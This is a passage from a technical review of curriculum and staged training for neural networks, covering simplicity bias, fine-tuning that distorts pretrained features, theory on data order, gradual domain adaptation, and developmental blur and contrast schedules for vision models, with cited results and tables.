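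This tendency to use the simplest useful feature is called simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues measured simplicity in artificial data by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the categories. When one simple feature was available alongside 249 more complex ones, a network used only the simple one. Networks even relied on a simple feature that was right 95% of the time when complex features were right every time. After the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks learned the complex ones without difficulty.

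Simplicity bias appears even in ordinary training on mixed data, but training on easy examples first could make it worse. If the network that scores the examples' difficulty recognises cows by the grass around them, it will score a cow on grass as easy and a cow on a beach as hard. The first stage would then leave out the pictures showing that grass is an unreliable clue.

This is a plausible risk, but Shah and colleagues did not test a curriculum. Their results also suggest how staging might help, since a first stage without the shortcut would force the network to learn something else. The network might still switch to the shortcut as soon as a later stage introduced it.

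It is also unclear how extreme the bias is in real pictures. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. It supplies one, but only for networks with a single hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that the bias can do harm even when the data are balanced and have no obvious shortcuts, if one group's examples are more complex than another's. An easy-first curriculum might add to this harm by leaving the more complex group until last.

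### Fine-tuning that distorts good features

A good first stage can also go to waste. Many systems begin with pretraining on a large, varied collection, followed by fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples of the task they will perform. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared three ways of carrying out the second stage. They could adjust all the weights at once, adjust only the last layer, or train the last layer first and then adjust everything. Their ten tests included moving from sketches to photographs and from satellite images of North America to images of Africa and Europe. The average accuracies were:

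| Second stage | Familiar data | After a shift |
|---|---|---|
| All weights at once | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then all weights | 85.7% | 68.9% |

On familiar data, ordinary fine-tuning did better than training only the last layer, but after a shift it did about seven points worse. A researcher who tested only on familiar data would have chosen the less robust method.

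A small example shows how this happens. Suppose the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has found the feature x₁ + x₂, which the last layer only needs to double. In the fine-tuning examples, x₂ is always zero. If only the last layer trains, it learns to multiply the feature by 2, and the system is right everywhere. If instead all the weights train together and the last layer starts from zero, the correction is split between the last layer and the feature. The last layer ends up multiplying by about 1.25, and the feature becomes about 1.6x₁ + x₂. The system's answer is then 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is correct on the fine-tuning examples but wrong whenever x₂ is not zero.

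Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear networks. Fine-tuning changes the features only in the directions that the new examples cover, and the last layer adapts to the changed features. The two-step method avoids most of the distortion because the last layer is already nearly right when the other weights start to move. In one image test, it changed the features about one-twentieth as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. Stopping ordinary fine-tuning early did not solve the problem. It averaged 61.3% even when the researchers used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point, compared with 67.1% for training only the last layer.

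The problem depends on good pretrained features and a large shift. On the re-collected ImageNet, where the shift is small, adjusting all the weights did slightly better than training the last layer alone. The two-step method still matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on all ten shifts.

Staging clearly helps here, and the fine-tuning examples are the same with or without it. The result shows that a later stage of training on narrow data can damage features that would have worked after a shift. But it doesn't support starting with easy or blurred examples, because the two steps differ in which weights are trained, not in the order of the data.

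A longer first stage may make this damage worse. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, from different points in its pretraining and trained each to follow instructions. Before this second stage, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it was more than 2% worse on several standard tests. The learning rate had also fallen during pretraining, which could have affected the comparison, but they found the same pattern in much smaller models trained with a full learning-rate schedule for each pretraining length.

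Springer and colleagues found that adding the same amount of random noise to a model's weights did more damage the longer the model had been pretrained, so fine-tuning can disrupt more of what it has learned. They saw no such decline in performance in a model with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Smaller changes during fine-tuning reduce the damage but can also prevent the model from learning the new task well.

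## What theory says about the order of training

In the experiments so far, some networks kept the effects of a first stage and others lost them. Mathematical results help explain why, at least for systems simple enough to analyse. They also show more clearly whether the order of the data can still matter after training has run until the loss stops falling.

### A bound without an order in it

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a standard upper bound on error under distribution shift. It covers systems that sort inputs into two categories. Let S be the source of the training data, T the source of the data in use (the target), and h a classifier from some family, such as all networks of one design. Then, with high probability,

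error of h on T ≤ error of h on S + ½ d(S,T) + sampling term + λ

Training lowers the error on S. The term ½ d(S,T) measures how much the two sources differ for this family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family disagree with each other at some rate on S and at some rate on T, and ½ d(S,T) is the largest difference between those rates for any pair. Measuring disagreement doesn't require the right answers, so researchers can estimate this term from unlabelled inputs. The sampling term allows for error in that estimate and shrinks as the samples grow. λ is the lowest total error on S and T that any single classifier in the family can achieve. If no classifier in the family does well on both, λ is large and a low error on S guarantees little about the error on T.

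The bound holds for every classifier in the family at once, however the trainer found it. If a staged schedule and a mixed one produce classifiers with the same error on S, the bound gives both the same guarantee. As with domain randomisation, order can then matter only by affecting which of several equally good solutions training finds, a choice that an underspecified task leaves open.

The content of the training data does change the guarantee. Suppose training gives weight α to errors on T and 1 − α to errors on S. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the weighted error then differs from the error on T by at most

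(1 − α) · (½ d(S,T) + λ)

Giving half the weight to target data halves the possible gap, whatever order the examples come in. This supports the variety view, but only if the variety includes the target. Some adaptive curricula for agents have a different guarantee, about the worst regret across environments. That guarantee also comes from what training minimises, not from an easy-to-hard order.

### Shape and texture with two weights

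A small example shows how order can select a solution. A classifier has to tell cats from dogs using shape and texture. Each feature is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and the right answer is also +1 or −1. The classifier computes

prediction = w₁ · shape + w₂ · texture

In normal pictures the two features always agree, so the squared error on every picture is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly.

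*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) shows that if gradient descent, the standard training procedure, reaches a perfect fit on a loss of this kind, it reaches whichever of these solutions is closest to its starting point. If training starts from zero, that solution is (½, ½). For a cat with a dog's fur, this classifier outputs ½ − ½ = 0, which favors neither class.

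Suppose instead that training starts with silhouettes, which have no texture (texture = 0). Only w₁ can change, and the weights become (1, 0). Training on normal pictures then doesn't change the weights, because they already add up to 1 and the error is zero. The classifier now correctly classifies the cat with a dog's fur.

This looks like a success for staging, but mixing the silhouettes with normal pictures gives the same weights. Silhouettes require w₁ = 1, normal pictures require w₁ + w₂ = 1, and only (1, 0) satisfies both. The table shows what happens under five schedules:

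| Training data | Final weights (w₁, w₂) | Prediction for a cat with a dog's fur (should be +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures only | (½, ½) | 0 |
| Silhouettes, then normal pictures | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Silhouettes and normal pictures mixed | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Normal pictures, then silhouettes | (1, ½) | ½ |
| Patches of fur, then normal pictures | (0, 1) | −1 |

Training first on patches of fur, which have no shape, is worse than having no first stage. The resulting texture classifier is perfect on normal pictures but confidently wrong whenever shape and texture conflict. The Ben-David bound is the same for this classifier as for the robust one, which uses shape. The two classifiers agree on every normal picture and disagree on every conflicting one, so ½ d(S,T) is 1, while λ is 0 because the shape classifier is right on both kinds of picture. The bound therefore permits both classifiers an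 error of 100% on conflicting pictures, which is the texture classifier's actual error, although the shape classifier makes no errors.

The first stage has a lasting effect because normal pictures always change both weights by the same amount. Training on them can correct the sum w₁ + w₂ but leaves the difference w₁ − w₂ unchanged, and that difference determines what happens when the features conflict.

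Most trainers also use weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Training on normal pictures keeps restoring the sum of the weights but not their difference. If weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.01% per step, the difference halves about every 6,900 steps, and the staged solution drifts from (1, 0) towards (½, ½). The prediction for the cat with a dog's fur keeps the right sign but shrinks towards zero, so a little noise could reverse it.

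Weight decay barely moves the mixed solution, because the silhouettes keep pushing w₁ back towards 1. If it adds 0.01 · (w₁² + w₂²) to the average loss, a classifier trained on equal numbers of silhouettes and normal pictures ends at about (0.98, 0.02). Replaying some silhouettes in the second stage protects a staged classifier in the same way. If they make up 5% of that stage, the classifier ends at about (0.86, 0.14). In this example, training on silhouettes and then normal pictures never does better than training on the mixture. With weight decay it does worse, though replay narrows the gap.

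Real features are rarely so evenly matched. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a nonlinear problem with a simple shortcut and a more complex feature that gives the right answer. It proves that when the shortcut's correlation with the answer is as strong as possible, the shortcut eventually suppresses the other feature. Ordinary training may therefore end closer to (0, 1) than to (½, ½), which makes data without the shortcut more valuable, whether they come first or are mixed in with the rest.

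### Early shortcuts that survive fine-tuning

In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) make the same argument for linear models with any number of features. Each training example can change the weights only in the direction of its own input. If the second stage has fewer examples than features, it leaves the weights unchanged in some directions, and a shortcut learned in the first stage can survive there.

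They then looked for this effect in real networks. They put a yellow square on some of ImageNet's dog pictures, trained a network on the dataset, and fine-tuned it on new tasks whose pictures had no squares. Adding the square to test pictures then caused more mistakes than it did in networks first trained without the squares. The effect was weaker but still present when fine-tuning changed all the weights instead of only the last layer.

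Natural shortcuts also survived fine-tuning. In one experiment, the first stage showed people with dogs but never with cats. After fine-tuning on pictures of cats and dogs without people, the network was still sensitive to people. Even a network trained on the standard ImageNet pictures, in which a yellow circle is often a tennis ball, remained sensitive to yellow circles after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch were not sensitive to them.

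In the second stage, the researchers added squares at random to pictures of every category to remove the yellow-square shortcut. This removed it when all the weights could change, but not when only the last layer could. Training only the last layer had protected good features in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, but it can also preserve bad features learned in the first stage.

### Returning to earlier stages

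In the two-weight example, each stage moves the weights to the nearest point that fits that stage's data. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) studies this process, called projection, for linear models that learn a series of tasks. It assumes that one set of weights can solve every task, as (1, 0) does here.

Projection also gives the result of repeatedly returning to earlier stages. If the weights start at zero and each round trains to convergence on normal pictures and then on silhouettes, the weights go through (½, ½), (1, ½), (¾, ¼), (1, ¼) and so on. The texture weight halves in every round, and the classifier approaches (1, 0), the solution that mixed training reaches directly. The large effect that order has after one round therefore almost disappears after many.

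*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) uses the same picture to bound forgetting when tasks arrive in random order. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) extends it to a class of deep networks if weight decay is very weak. Both still assume that a joint solution exists. If there isn't one, the last stage can undo what earlier stages achieved, however often the trainer repeats them.

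### When a curriculum changes the final solution

Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021), in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, worked out how a curriculum affects a slightly richer system. A single-layer "student" network learns to reproduce the answers of a single-layer "teacher" network whose weights the researchers know. In the main analysis, the teacher's answers depend on only half of its inputs, and the student has to learn which half. The irrelevant inputs don't vary in easy examples, but they vary as much as the relevant ones in hard examples.

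When the student saw each example only once, training on easy examples before hard ones sped up learning. It also gave the best final accuracy, followed by shuffled and then hard-first training, but the differences were modest. This ranking held only with well-chosen settings, and hard-first training could do best when the student started with large weights.

The benefit vanished when the student trained to convergence at each stage. Its loss has a single minimum, and only the last stage's data determine where that is, so the student ends there wherever the first stage left it. The two-feature classifier drifts back towards (½, ½) for the same reason, since weight decay replaces its many perfect solutions with a single minimum. In such systems, the earlier stages make no difference after convergence.

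Saglietti and colleagues restored a lasting effect by changing the loss. In the second stage they added a penalty for moving away from the weights W₁ that the first stage had produced:

second-stage loss + (γ/2) · ‖W − W₁‖²

The number γ sets how strongly the penalty ties the stages together. With the best settings and few relevant inputs, easy-first training was now clearly more accurate than training on all the data at once. Hard-first training was usually more accurate too, but by a smaller margin, so part of the gain came from splitting the data by difficulty and linking the stages. When more than half of the inputs were relevant, splitting the data could lower accuracy overall.

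They also tried this on pairs of CIFAR-10 pictures, where a one-layer network had to classify the left picture and ignore the right one. Starting with a faint right picture improved accuracy on the hardest pairs, especially when a large share of the pairs were easy.

These comparisons are mostly about speed and ordinary accuracy, because the training data already included the noise levels used to compare the schedules. But the theory also has something to offer on robustness. The student's accuracy is

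½ + (1/π) · arcsin( R / √(T · (Q_r + Δ · Q_i)) )

Here R measures the student's agreement with the teacher, T is the size of the teacher's weights, Q_r and Q_i are the sizes of the student's weights on relevant and irrelevant inputs, and Δ is the amount of irrelevant variation. If Q_i were zero, increasing Δ would not affect accuracy. A curriculum that reduced Q_i without lowering R would therefore make the student more robust to irrelevant variation, but mixed training could also reduce Q_i.

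*A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) calculated the best order of examples and the best learning rate together for a similar student model. Training from easy to hard was best in every case considered, but only when the learning rate also changed during training, because hard examples benefit from a lower rate. A test that uses one fixed learning rate could therefore miss a real advantage of easy-to-hard training.

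*Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning with Shared Linear Representation* (2026) reports that training on low-noise tasks before noisier ones gives a lower final error. Its upper bound on the curriculum's error depends on the average noise across the tasks, while its bound for pooling all the tasks depends on the noisiest ones. If half the data had a noise variance of 1 and half had 9, the curriculum's bound would use 5 and the pooled bound 9. Since both are upper bounds, the comparison doesn't prove that pooling does worse.

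### Landscapes with several valleys

Deep networks have loss landscapes with many valleys, so the first stage of training could have a lasting effect without an added penalty. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues, 2024) analyses a problem in which this happens. The inputs form four clusters, two for each category, arranged so that no straight line separates the categories. A network needs at least four hidden units, one for each cluster. If two units start near the same cluster, another cluster may never get a unit.

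The researchers made the clusters easier to see at first by tripling their distance from the centre, then reduced the distance to normal over the first tenth of training. At medium noise, the staged network covered more clusters on average than a shuffled control and ended with a lower loss, so the order of training had changed which valley in the loss it reached. At low noise, it covered slightly fewer clusters than the control, because the strong early signal committed it to the nearest valley, good or bad. At high noise, every schedule did little better than chance.

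The advantage disappeared in large enough networks. With many hidden units, some will start near each cluster by chance, so a curriculum can add little. This could explain why Wu and colleagues found almost no benefit from reordering data for standard image classifiers. It also suggests that results from very small networks may overstate how much a curriculum helps large ones.

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, found an effect of order in people as well as in small networks. They taught 207 people to sort drawings of bugs into "good" and "bad". One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the eight bugs, and the other two were exceptions. Everyone saw each bug equally often over 240 trials, but the exceptions came mostly late, mostly early or evenly spread. The researchers also trained one network on each person's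 exact sequence. The table shows the share that had learned both the rule and the exceptions by the final test:

| Exceptions came | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly late | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Evenly spread | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Mostly early | 19.4% | 29.2% |

Rubruck and colleagues' explanation is that learners quickly settle on the simple rule and stop using the other features. When a feature has almost no influence on a network's hidden units, training barely corrects its weights, so its influence recovers slowly. They argue that introducing the exceptions gradually helps the learner use those features again.

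This counts against the worry that starting with easy examples must entrench a shortcut, since the networks that started with the rule were the least likely to rely on it alone at the end. Their advantage on exceptions also appeared in 34 of the 35 combinations of network settings tested. But exceptions made up half of the last training block in the rule-first schedule, a quarter in the even one and none in the reverse one, so recent practice could account for much of the difference. Training was also short. The study is good evidence that order affects early learning, but it didn't test a distribution shift, because the final test used the same eight bugs as training.

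The most useful order need not run from easy to hard. In *The Order Is The Message* (2026), a network trained on examples in a structured sequence moved towards a general solution from the first pass through the data, whereas networks normally memorise the examples long before they generalise. The paper also cites a 2021 demonstration that an attacker can damage or manipulate a network just by choosing the order of ordinary training examples. These results rule out the strongest version of the variety view, that order never matters, but they do not show that a developmental order is a good one.

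### Parity and the speed of learning

The clearest mathematical proof in favour of a curriculum concerns parity problems. An input is a list of d bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them, but the learner doesn't know which k. Changing any one of those k bits changes the answer.

If every bit is +1 or −1 with equal probability, no single bit gives any information about the answer, and gradient descent has very little to go on. Suppose instead that the bits are mostly +1, with an average value of μ. The covariance between a relevant bit and the answer, which measures how far they vary together, is

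μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1)

*Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) studies a curriculum that trains first on sparse inputs, which contain few −1s, and then on the full data set. On sparse inputs with five relevant bits and a mean bit value of μ = 0.98, each relevant bit has a covariance of about 0.037 with the parity label, compared with zero for an irrelevant bit. When sparse inputs are only a small share of the data, ordinary training mixes them with the others, which dilutes this signal.

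Abbe and colleagues proved that, if sparse inputs make up less than about 1/d⁴ of the data, the curriculum needs roughly d training steps, while shuffled training of a similar-sized network needs at least about d². For 100-bit inputs (d = 100), that is about a hundredfold difference, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both schedules draw on the same data distribution, so the curriculum changes the order and emphasis of the examples without adding material.

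The proof assumes that the curriculum network trains one layer at a time with a specially chosen loss. Its lower limit for shuffled training applies to gradient descent with added noise and large batches, and to parities of at least six bits. With 100 bits, fewer than one input in 100 million would be sparse, so the trainer would need an enormous data set to find enough sparse ones.

Experiments with a more ordinary network showed a similar but less reliable pattern. The curriculum reduced the number of examples needed to learn a five-bit parity, most clearly when 1% of the inputs were sparse, but it slowed learning when half of them were. It also hardly helped with one of the more complicated functions tested, and it helped the network learn only part of another.

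This result concerns training speed and the amount of data needed. The researchers tested accuracy on the same mixture they trained on. A network that has learned the exact parity rule is right on every input, so once both schedules have found the rule, neither network is more robust than the other. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves an advantage for curricula in a setting closer to today's language models, where a transformer learns to reason from feedback on its final answers alone.

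### Adapting through small shifts

The strongest theoretical case for staging under distribution shift involves unlabelled data. A trainer has labelled examples from the past and unlabelled ones from every period since, and wants a classifier that works on current data. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) studied self-training, in which the classifier labels the new examples itself and then trains on those labels. In gradual self-training, it does this one period at a time, in order.

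Suppose a classifier labels every old example correctly, and each example lies at least a certain distance, called the margin, from the boundary between the categories. If each example shifts by less than that margin in the next period, the classifier still labels them all correctly. Training on those labels produces a new boundary with a full margin around the new examples, and the process can repeat. If the classifier skipped straight to the final period, most examples might have crossed the boundary, and it would then train on its own wrong labels.

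For a classifier that starts with some errors, Kumar and colleagues proved that one step gives

new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) · old loss + α* + sampling term

Here ρ is the largest distance any example moves, 1/R is the target margin in training, and α* is the lowest loss possible on the new data. The proof requires ρ to be smaller than the margin, the balance between the categories to stay the same, and some linear classifier to work well in every period. Even then, the factor in front of the old loss is at least 2, so the guarantee weakens quickly. A loss of 1% could grow to 32% in five steps, even ignoring the other terms. The paper includes a constructed example in which the loss does grow exponentially.

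In experiments the method worked much better than that. One test used handwritten digits rotated gradually by up to 60 degrees. Another used American high-school portraits from 1905 to 1973, which the classifier had to sort by gender, and a third used artificial data. The accuracies on the final period were:

| Training after the labelled data | Artificial data | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
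| None | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Final period only | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| All periods pooled | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| One period at a time | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

Pooling used the same unlabelled pictures as the gradual method, so the 50-point difference on rotated digits is strong evidence that order can matter under distribution shift. Order matters here because the classifier produces the labels. With pooling, the original classifier labels steeply rotated digits straight away and gets most of them wrong. If people had labelled every picture correctly, this reason for training in order would not apply. The trainer needs unlabelled pictures from the final period, so the method adapts a classifier to a known shift but does not prepare it for unknown ones. The guarantee also does not cover how well the final classifier handles the original data.

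The intermediate pictures have to show digits at intermediate angles. When each stage just replaced some upright digits with steeply rotated ones, the mixture changed gradually but no digit was partly rotated, and accuracy was 33.5%, no better than going directly to the final period. Training also had to include regularisation, which here meant techniques that stop a network from fitting its data too closely. In a separate comparison, accuracy on rotated digits fell from 84% to 46% without it, because when a classifier already fits its own labels, further training on them changes it little.

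Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the exponential guarantee with a much better one. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, it is

final error ≤ original error + TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT)

where T is the number of steps, Δ is the average distance between neighbouring periods, and n is the number of examples in each. The product TΔ is the length of the whole path, so the intermediate data should lead to the target as directly as possible. Too few steps leave large jumps between periods, while too many let labelling errors accumulate. In tests on four data sets, the final error first fell and then rose as the number of steps increased.

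*Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) models the change from one period to the next as continuous, and reports 97.0% accuracy on rotated digits and 87.6% on portraits. Intermediate data still mattered, since removing the intermediate rotation reduced accuracy the most in the paper's tests of which intermediate data to use.

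## Does order matter when the images are the same?

In the two-weight example, the classifier learned to use shape whether the silhouettes came first or appeared throughout training. Several groups have run similar comparisons on real image classifiers. They blur the training pictures, remove faint detail or weaken the colours, then restore the pictures in stages, much as a child's sight matures. Training on degraded pictures can help by itself, so testing the effect of order requires a comparison with networks that saw similar pictures in another order, or mixed with clean ones.

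### A fifth of the pictures blurred

Raj and colleagues compared the most schedules. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes, using Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The width of the blur is set by σ, measured in pixels. The staged schedule used σ = 2 for the first 13 passes, mostly σ = 1 for the next 27, and mostly sharp pictures for the last 160.

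The later stages mixed blur levels because of replay. For every picture, the program chose a blur level at random from those used so far, with probabilities proportional to the lengths of their stages. In the last stage, 6.5% of the pictures therefore had strong blur, 13.5% had weak blur, and 80% were sharp. Over the whole run, about 36% of the pictures had some blur.

The table compares this schedule with the alternatives. Corruption error here is the plain average, not divided by AlexNet's.

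| Schedule | Error on clean pictures | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp pictures only | 5.43% | 24.60% |
| Staged, with replay | 6.63% | 17.58% |
| Strong blur on 20% of pictures throughout | 6.18% | 18.02% |
| Strong blur on a shrinking share of pictures | 6.33% | 20.28% |
| Strong blur for 20 passes, then only sharp pictures | 20.21% | 23.52% |
| "Reversed": sharp, then weak blur, then strong blur | 14.95% | 35.98% |
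| Strong blur on every picture | 67.67% | 68.16% |

Staging lowered the corruption error by 7.0 points. Blurring a constant 20% of the pictures lowered it by 6.6 points, with a smaller loss of accuracy on clean pictures. Raj and colleagues credit the remaining 0.4 points to the blurred start. But in a separate comparison, averaged over three runs, the same staged method had a corruption error of 18.78%. That differs from the figure in the table by 1.2 points, so a difference of 0.4 could easily be chance.

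The two networks were also trained on different pictures. About 16% of the staged network's pictures were strongly blurred and another 20% were weakly blurred, while the other network had strong blur on 20% and no weak blur. In these experiments, networks trained with more blur were generally more robust. When Raj and colleagues lengthened the blurred stages from 5% to 40% of training, corruption error fell from 19% to 17.3%. The staged network's small advantage might therefore come from its extra blurred pictures.

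The network that saw a shrinking share of blurred pictures was also trained in stages, but it did worse on corrupted pictures than the network that saw a constant 20% blurred. Keeping some blurred pictures until the end of training seems to matter more than starting with a lot of them.

The reversed schedule changed the number of passes for each kind of picture as well as the order, so its error of 35.98% is not strong evidence for the developmental order. It had 13 passes of sharp pictures, 27 of weak blur and 160 of strong blur. A true reversal would have had 160 passes of mostly sharp pictures, then 27 of weak blur and 13 of strong blur. The result shows that a network trained mainly on strongly blurred pictures does badly, as does the last row of the table.

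Staged blur added to the benefit of other kinds of variety. Adding the blur schedule to RandAugment, which alters training pictures at random, lowered corruption error from 18.77% to 14.59%. Raj and colleagues did not try RandAugment with a constant share of blurred pictures, so this gain could also come from the blur itself rather than its schedule.

### Does forgetting explain the run without replay?

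The network that switched abruptly from strong blur to sharp pictures got 20% of clean pictures wrong, nearly four times as many as the ordinary network. Raj and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting and conclude that replay is necessary.

The abrupt run looks more like a network that never fully adapted to sharp pictures than one that forgot what it had learned. It trained only on sharp pictures for its last 180 passes, so it had no chance to forget them. If it had forgotten the blurred stage, it should have ended up much like the ordinary network, which got about 5% of clean pictures and 25% of corrupted ones wrong. Instead, its error rose by only 3 points from clean to corrupted pictures, compared with 19 for the ordinary network. The network trained only on strong blur also had a very small gap.

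Lasting harm from early blur could be the cause, but 20 passes is a short time. In Achille and colleagues' experiments on the same pictures, networks recovered if the blur ended within the first 40 passes or so. The run may also have gone wrong. Repeating it with several random seeds, and resetting the learning rate when the blur ends, would help show which explanation is right.

Raj and colleagues do have evidence of forgetting elsewhere. Their networks got much worse at recognising blurred pictures soon after the switch to sharp ones, so they introduced replay. Replay is a sensible remedy for this forgetting, even if it doesn't account for the 20% error on clean pictures.

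### Blur that never goes away

In other experiments, too, networks lost their tolerance of blur when the blurred pictures stopped. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, trained AlexNet to sort photographs into 16 categories. They trained eight networks on each schedule, each for 60 passes. The staged networks started with a blur of σ = 4, which fell by one every ten passes, so the last 20 passes used only sharp pictures. The mixed networks saw a random half of the pictures in every batch blurred at σ = 4 throughout training.

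On blurred test pictures, the staged networks did only slightly better than networks never trained on blur. The mixed networks performed about as well as people across a wide range of blur. Longer training and different starting learning rates did not improve the staged networks. The mixed networks trained more on the strongest blur, for the equivalent of 30 passes rather than ten, but the staged networks trained on blur of some strength for 40 passes and kept almost no benefit.

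This result also weakens the defence of staging that a falling learning rate will protect what a network learned early. The learning rate in these networks fell tenfold after 20 passes and tenfold again after 40, so the final sharp-only stage used a hundredth of the original rate. The networks still ended up with little tolerance of blur.

Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, recall a similar result from their earlier work. Networks trained on objects that gradually went from blurred to clear could recognise blurred objects at first but quickly lost the ability. Jinsi and colleagues describe an experiment by Avberšek and others in which the benefits of a blurred start lasted only if blurred pictures stayed in the training data. Faces seem to be an exception, though even there Katzhendler and Weinshall found that mixing worked better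 than staging.

Jang and Tong's 2024 experiments show how much mixing can achieve without stages. They trained eight kinds of convolutional network on ImageNet. In the strong version, each picture was equally likely to be sharp or to be blurred by 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels, so four fifths of the pictures were blurred. In the weak version, 69% of the pictures were sharp and most of the rest were only slightly blurred, which roughly matches how often people see things out of focus in daily life.

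Accuracy improved significantly on 14 of 19 kinds of image corruption. Networks trained with strong blur coped much better with other kinds of blur and with random noise, pixelation and compression, none of which they had seen in training. They also chose shape over texture more than 60% of the time, far more often than the ordinary networks. Under one mild adversarial attack, their accuracy was 19.6%, compared with 13.6% for ordinary networks.

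Mixing has limits too. Yoshihara and colleagues found that their mixed training increased shape bias only slightly. When they left blurred pictures of one of the 16 categories out of training, the network recognised 19% of the blurred test pictures in that category, compared with 78% in the others. When they did this for half the categories, the network recognised only 5% of the blurred pictures in those categories, which is no better than guessing. The networks had mostly learned to recognise particular blurred objects, and had learned much less about handling blur in general. A staged schedule might conceivably teach a more general skill, but Yoshihara and colleagues did not run this test on their staged networks.

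### Blur, contrast and colour together

Blur is only one part of a newborn's poor sight. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, collected measurements of human acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision from birth to age 25 and fitted a smooth curve to each. During training, the simulated age t, in months, determines how the program alters every picture:

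1. It blurs the picture to match a person's acuity at that age. For a picture 224 pixels wide, newborn vision of 20/600 corresponds to σ of about 9 pixels and adult vision of 20/20 to about 0.3.
2. It splits the picture into wave patterns of different widths (a Fourier transform), deletes the patterns whose power falls below a threshold, and puts the rest back together.
3. It blends the colour picture with a grey copy. A newborn's picture is completely grey and an adult's has full colour.

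The contrast threshold in the second step is

T(t) = β · P · (1 − C(t)) / max(t/λ, 1)

Here P is the power of the picture's strongest pattern, and C(t) is contrast sensitivity, which rises from near 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood. The constant β sets how severe the early limit is, and λ sets how quickly it relaxes. With the researchers' usual β of 0.0001, a newborn's picture loses every pattern with less than about a ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's power.

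Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on everyday objects, ageing them by two months with each pass in the version they used most. They also trained networks in which only some aspects of vision matured:

| What matured during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 0.34 |
| Acuity | 0.41 |
| Acuity and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

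Each figure comes from a single network, so the small difference between 0.41 and 0.44 may be due to chance, but the effect of contrast is too large to dismiss. Lu and colleagues propose that the strongest wide patterns in a picture carry the overall shape of an object, while the weak ones carry mostly texture. Blur removes the narrow patterns but leaves the weak wide ones. If they are right, most earlier experiments on staged vision, which used only blur, left out the most important factor, contrast.

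The table shows which kind of degradation matters, but not whether the order matters. To test that, the researchers trained three networks on the same settings for acuity, contrast and colour, but in random order instead of by age. From about 20 simulated months onward, the networks trained in the human order had a clearly higher shape bias than the shuffled ones, making more choices by shape and fewer by texture.

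This is the best evidence in vision that order matters. The chronological networks kept their early preference for shape even though they finished training on pictures full of texture, which should have pushed them towards using texture. The result therefore can't easily be explained by a network's tendency to do best on whatever it was trained on last. The low learning rate may have helped the preference survive, since it was 0.0001, a hundredth of the rate at which Yoshihara and colleagues started.

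Lu and colleagues tested the shuffled networks only for shape bias, so those networks provide no evidence that order improves robustness to corrupted pictures. The corruption tests compared the staged networks with ordinary ones, with adversarially trained ones, and with ones in which a single aspect of vision matured. The staged networks were about twice as accurate as ordinary networks under severe noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate under pixelation, compression and similar damage. But a network trained on the same degraded pictures in random order might have done just as well.

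Measuring shape bias can't replace the missing test. Geirhos and colleagues had already found that a network trained on repainted pictures had a high shape bias but did worse on blur. Lu and colleagues hid the outlines of objects in pictures of landscapes and city scenes. A network trained on repainted pictures identified only 14% of the hidden shapes, compared with 9% for an ordinary network and 36% for the most shape-biased version of the staged network. Two networks can therefore both prefer shape on the standard test but differ greatly in how well they identify shapes elsewhere.

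### The last stage as a confound

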